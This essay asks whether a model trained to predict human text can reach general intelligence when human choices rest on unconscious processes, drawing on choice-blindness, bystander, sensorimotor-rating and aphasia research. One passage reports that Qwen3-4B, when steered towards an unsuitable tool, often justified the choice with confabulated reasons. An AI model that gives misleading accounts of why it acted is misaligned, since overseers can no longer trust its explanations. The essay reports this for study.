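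This is good evidence that earlier experiments overstated how little people know about their choices, though it is less clear by how much. Participants looked at each switched picture for five seconds before explaining it, which gave them longer to notice. Someone who missed a switch might also have worked it out later, when they saw both pictures again and preferred the other one. But the result doesn't make people's explanations any better as training data, because whether people miss the switch or notice it and play along, they still fluently explain a choice they never made. Eight of the ten silent participants said they had given reasons for pictures they hadn't chosen.

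### What people write besides explanations

A model trained only on such explanations would mainly learn how people justify themselves, but people also write down what they and others did. Suppose a shop records which of four pairs of stockings each customer picks, and the shares from left to right are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, numbers invented to match the four-to-one ratio. A model that ignores position gives each pair a probability of 25% and has a log loss of 2 bits per choice. A model that has learned the shares has an average loss of about 1.85 bits. Training for a lower log loss therefore rewards the model for learning the influence of position, which the customers would deny. In the button experiments too, a participant's previous press predicted the next one at least as well as the brain scans did.

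Text also includes the results of research on people. Shepherd (2015), in *Scientific Challenges to Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, describes an experiment in which participants talking from separate rooms heard someone apparently having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85% got up to help before the recording ended, compared with 31% of those who thought five others were nearby. Bibb Latané and John Darley, who studied this effect in many settings, asked participants whether the presence of others had influenced them, and the participants persistently said no. A model trained on the psychology literature can learn about the effect from the published percentages, though it could never discover it from the participants' explanations alone.

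Grammar is the clearest example of an unconscious process that models learn from text. Nisbett and Wilson quote the psychologist George Mandler, who listed syntax and the production of language among the processes that people can't observe in themselves. English speakers say "a big red ball", not "a red big ball", but few could state the rule. A model can still learn it, because the sentences they write follow it. The BabyLM models learned much of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

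A model trained on text can learn about processes that the writers were never aware of. A defender of the objection could reply that the model has learned only to reproduce the unconscious process's results, not the process itself. That is possible, since models trained on planetary orbits could predict the planets' positions without using Newton's law. But general intelligence is an ability, so a different process would be enough if it also worked in unfamiliar cases.

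The objection still applies to processes whose inputs never appear in text. The Transmitter gives the example of professional baseball players, who can anticipate a pitch from small movements the pitcher makes just before releasing the ball, often without knowing which movements they are using. Nobody writes down details such as the angle of the pitcher's wrist, though newspapers report whether the batter hit the ball.

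| Unconscious influence or process | Does text contain what it starts from? | Does text contain the result? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering the words in a sentence | Always | Always |
| Helping less when others are present | Sometimes | Often |
| Preferring the item on the right | Rarely | Often |
| Anticipating a pitch | Almost never | Only as a hit or a miss |

A predictor can learn the first of these in great detail. In the last, it has to treat most of the variation as noise, no matter how much text it reads. Even if text contains both the starting point and the result, there may be too many steps between them to recover. Magen and colleagues proved that some computations are easy to learn from complete traces but infeasible to learn from inputs and answers alone. Nobody knows how much of human unconscious thought is like that, but grammar is one part that isn't.

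The best reply is that developers can record what writers leave out. They could film pitchers and turn the video into tokens, as Agüera y Arcas's team did with recorded speech. The objection therefore applies only to training on text alone, since next-token prediction can use other data.

### What models learn about the senses

Perception and movement depend heavily on processing that people can't describe, so they are a good place to look for gaps in what text can teach. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues cite earlier research in which people born with limited vision had concepts of colour similar to those of sighted people, and in which language models learned some of the structure of colour from text. In their own experiment, they asked four models to rate about 4,400 words, using the same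 instructions researchers had given thousands of people. The questions included how exciting a word is, how strongly people experience what it names by smell, and how much they use their hands with it.

The researchers compared each model's ratings with those of individual people. The table gives the number of rating scales on which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less than people agreed with one another.

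| Type of scale | GPT-3.5 (text only) | PaLM (text only) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sensory nor motor | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Sensory | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Motor | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The text-only models matched people on some scales, but not on any about the senses or movement. Xu and colleagues found that models trained on images were closer to people on scales related to vision. But training on images can't fully explain GPT-4's better results, because Gemini was also trained on images and still fell short on every sensory scale. All four models are several generations old.

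A model that rates words poorly may still have the relevant information. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings and then compared how it and people arranged 1,572 English words by similarity. The correlation between the two arrangements rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised it to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the correlation for movement also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. The model probably already had much of the relevant information without using it in its ratings. It also accepts images, so the information need not all have come from text. Training it to answer questions about sensory experience instead of giving ratings helped much less, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the rating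 task.

Even a perfect match would show only that a model has learned what people say about smelling a rose or gripping a hammer. The Transmitter describes a person at a crowded party who gets jostled and keeps a drink from spilling without noticing the adjustment. A model could rate "drink" correctly on every scale without having learned how to make that movement. *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience* (Aru, Larkum and Shine, 2023) makes the point more broadly, saying that text is "no match for the dynamic complexity of the natural world". It adds that nothing prevents developers from giving future systems richer inputs. If general intelligence has to include physical skill, this gap is good evidence that text alone is not sufficient, but it is much weaker evidence that text is not sufficient for proving theorems or planning a journey.

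### Reasoning without language

The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and the cognitive scientists Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in *Nature* in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication, and that people don't need it to think. In brain scans, regions that respond strongly to language respond little while people do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their ability to produce and understand language after brain damage, can still do arithmetic, reason about causes and work out what somebody else believes. Conversely, some people with intellectual disabilities speak fluently and grammatically.

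This supports the worry about text better than the button experiments do, because it concerns reasoning rather than arbitrary choices. If reasoning happens mostly outside the language system, then a model trained on language learns from the output of a system that does little of the reasoning.

But the model isn't limited to what the language system does. The notation for Othello moves plays no part in choosing a move, yet Othello-GPT learned to track the state of the board from the notation alone. Similarly, the content of a sentence can depend on reasoning elsewhere in the writer's brain, and a model may have to do some equivalent reasoning to predict the sentence well. The separation of language from thought in the brain therefore doesn't show that reasoning can't be learned from words.

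Aphasia also usually affects people who have used language for decades. Their remaining abilities show that an adult can reason after losing language, but not that a child could learn to reason equally well without it.

The evidence does show one difference between people and current language models, which rely much more on writing down their steps. People with severe aphasia can work through several steps of a problem when they can hardly form a sentence, so their working memory for those steps can't depend on fluent language. The models tested on star graphs could plan only a few steps ahead without writing the steps down. People can also speak fluently while reasoning poorly, so a model's fluent writing is no evidence that it reasons well.

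### Settling a choice many tokens ahead

In the procedural version of the objection, the brain commits to choices seconds in advance, while a token predictor settles nothing beyond the next token. Both claims are doubtful. The early fMRI signal may reflect only a bias, as Shepherd also argues. He describes an experiment by Han-Gue Jo and others in which an expert meditator noticed an urge to move and then waited as long as possible. A readiness potential preceded the urge, but the meditator could delay the movement for up to three seconds.

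The claim about token predictors is false, since models can have a rhyme or a tool choice largely in place before they write it. But writing one token at a time does limit which choices a model can settle in advance. A standard language model's internal activity after $t$ tokens depends only on its fixed parameters and the text so far:

$$\mathbf{s}_t=f(x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

If the text so far determines a choice, the model's activity can represent that choice immediately and at every later token for as long as the relevant text stays in the input, which may be many thousands of tokens. There is no fixed limit, such as seventeen words, on how far in advance a choice can be settled.

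A person can also settle a choice that the text doesn't determine. For example, someone playing twenty questions can secretly pick an otter and answer every question about it. A model that plays without writing down its pick has nowhere to keep an arbitrary choice. If the answers so far fit both an otter and a beaver, and the model would name each half the time, it hasn't settled on either, and a random draw at the end decides which one it names. Running that last step again might produce the other animal, which would also fit all the earlier answers.

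The second version is partly right, because a token-by-token system can't carry forward an arbitrary choice unless something in its text fixes it. People can, and the participants in the fMRI experiments might have been doing so. The limit is easy to get around, though, because a model that writes private reasoning before it replies can record its choice there, for example by writing "otter". The limit also makes little difference to problems that have a best answer, because the text determines what the model should say and the difficulty is in working it out. On such problems, a model is limited by the number of steps it can complete before it writes something, not by the number of tokens before the answer.

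### Whether similar timing means a similar mechanism

Some people defend language models with the reverse argument, that people's conscious reasoning doesn't cause their choices either. The button experiments are poor evidence for this, because the participants had no reasons to weigh, and the readiness potential was much weaker before choices that mattered.

The seizure experiment is more relevant because it shows that unnoticed influences can affect a serious decision. But an influence on a decision isn't its whole cause. Nearly a third of the people who thought five others were nearby still got up to help, presumably because someone seemed to be in danger.

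Other support for the reverse argument comes from experiments on the feeling of being in control. In Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley's experiment, a participant and someone secretly working with the researchers moved a cursor together over pictures of objects. In some trials, the researchers' helper made the cursor stop at an object. Participants rated their own intention to stop there at 44 out of 100 if they had heard the object's name 30 seconds before the stop, and at 60 if they had heard it 5 seconds before. Wegner and Wheatley concluded that people can feel they willed an action that their thoughts didn't cause. Shepherd replies that researchers can fool people's eyesight too, but nobody concludes that vision is generally an illusion.

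Early signs of a choice in both brains and models are very weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because systems that work very differently can also determine an outcome before it is visible. For example, a traffic light's timer determines the next change many seconds before the lamp changes.

People's and language models' explanations resemble each other more closely. When researchers steered Qwen3-4B towards an unsuitable tool, the model often justified using it, much as participants in Johansson and colleagues' study explained why they liked a face they had rejected. But people constantly give reasons for what they have just done, and a model trained on human writing will learn to do the same. Imitation could therefore produce this resemblance whatever the underlying mechanisms are.

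The reverse argument is more convincing as a demand for consistency. A critic can't dismiss a model's intelligence just because its explanations fail to describe how it reached its answers, since people's explanations fail in the same way. The experiments with stockings and switched faces support that point even without the readiness potential. Hussain and colleagues make the same demand, but accept that the environment in which humans evolved may have been richer than online text and more likely to produce real cognition. A critic can still argue against models' intelligence from such differences or from models' unreliability, because sharing a fault with people doesn't show that models share their abilities.

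### Intelligence without awareness

If general intelligence is defined as an ability, it doesn't require awareness, though some people might think a system without awareness can't be intelligent, whatever it learns. The Transmitter cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth's distinction between intelligence, which is about doing, and consciousness, which is about experiencing.

People do many things without awareness. In blindsight, people with damage to the visual cortex report seeing nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when researchers ask them to guess, they can locate objects there or judge their movement more accurately than chance. Some can identify the emotion on a face they say they can't see. These abilities are narrow, and people have to be prompted to guess. The abilities show that perception can guide behaviour without awareness, but not that a person could solve a wide range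 of unfamiliar problems that way.

The late-words version of the objection depends on the idea that thinking can happen without awareness. Anyone who accepts this can't easily add that a model's processing isn't thought because the model is unaware of it. Practical Ethics' *Who's this 'we', Dr Soon?* similarly argues, in reply to the 2008 fMRI study, that the "we" who make decisions include our unconscious systems. Its example is saying sorry automatically after bumping into someone. The apology is still the person's own action, and might be less honest if they had deliberated first.

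Awareness might nevertheless accompany something that general intelligence needs. Dehaene argues that people consciously perceive something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, so that many processes can use it. In blindsight this broadcasting seems to fail. If solving unfamiliar problems requires this sharing, a generally intelligent machine would need it too. Aru and colleagues say that software can do this and that some recent AI systems include something similar, though under other theories of consciousness such systems would not be conscious.
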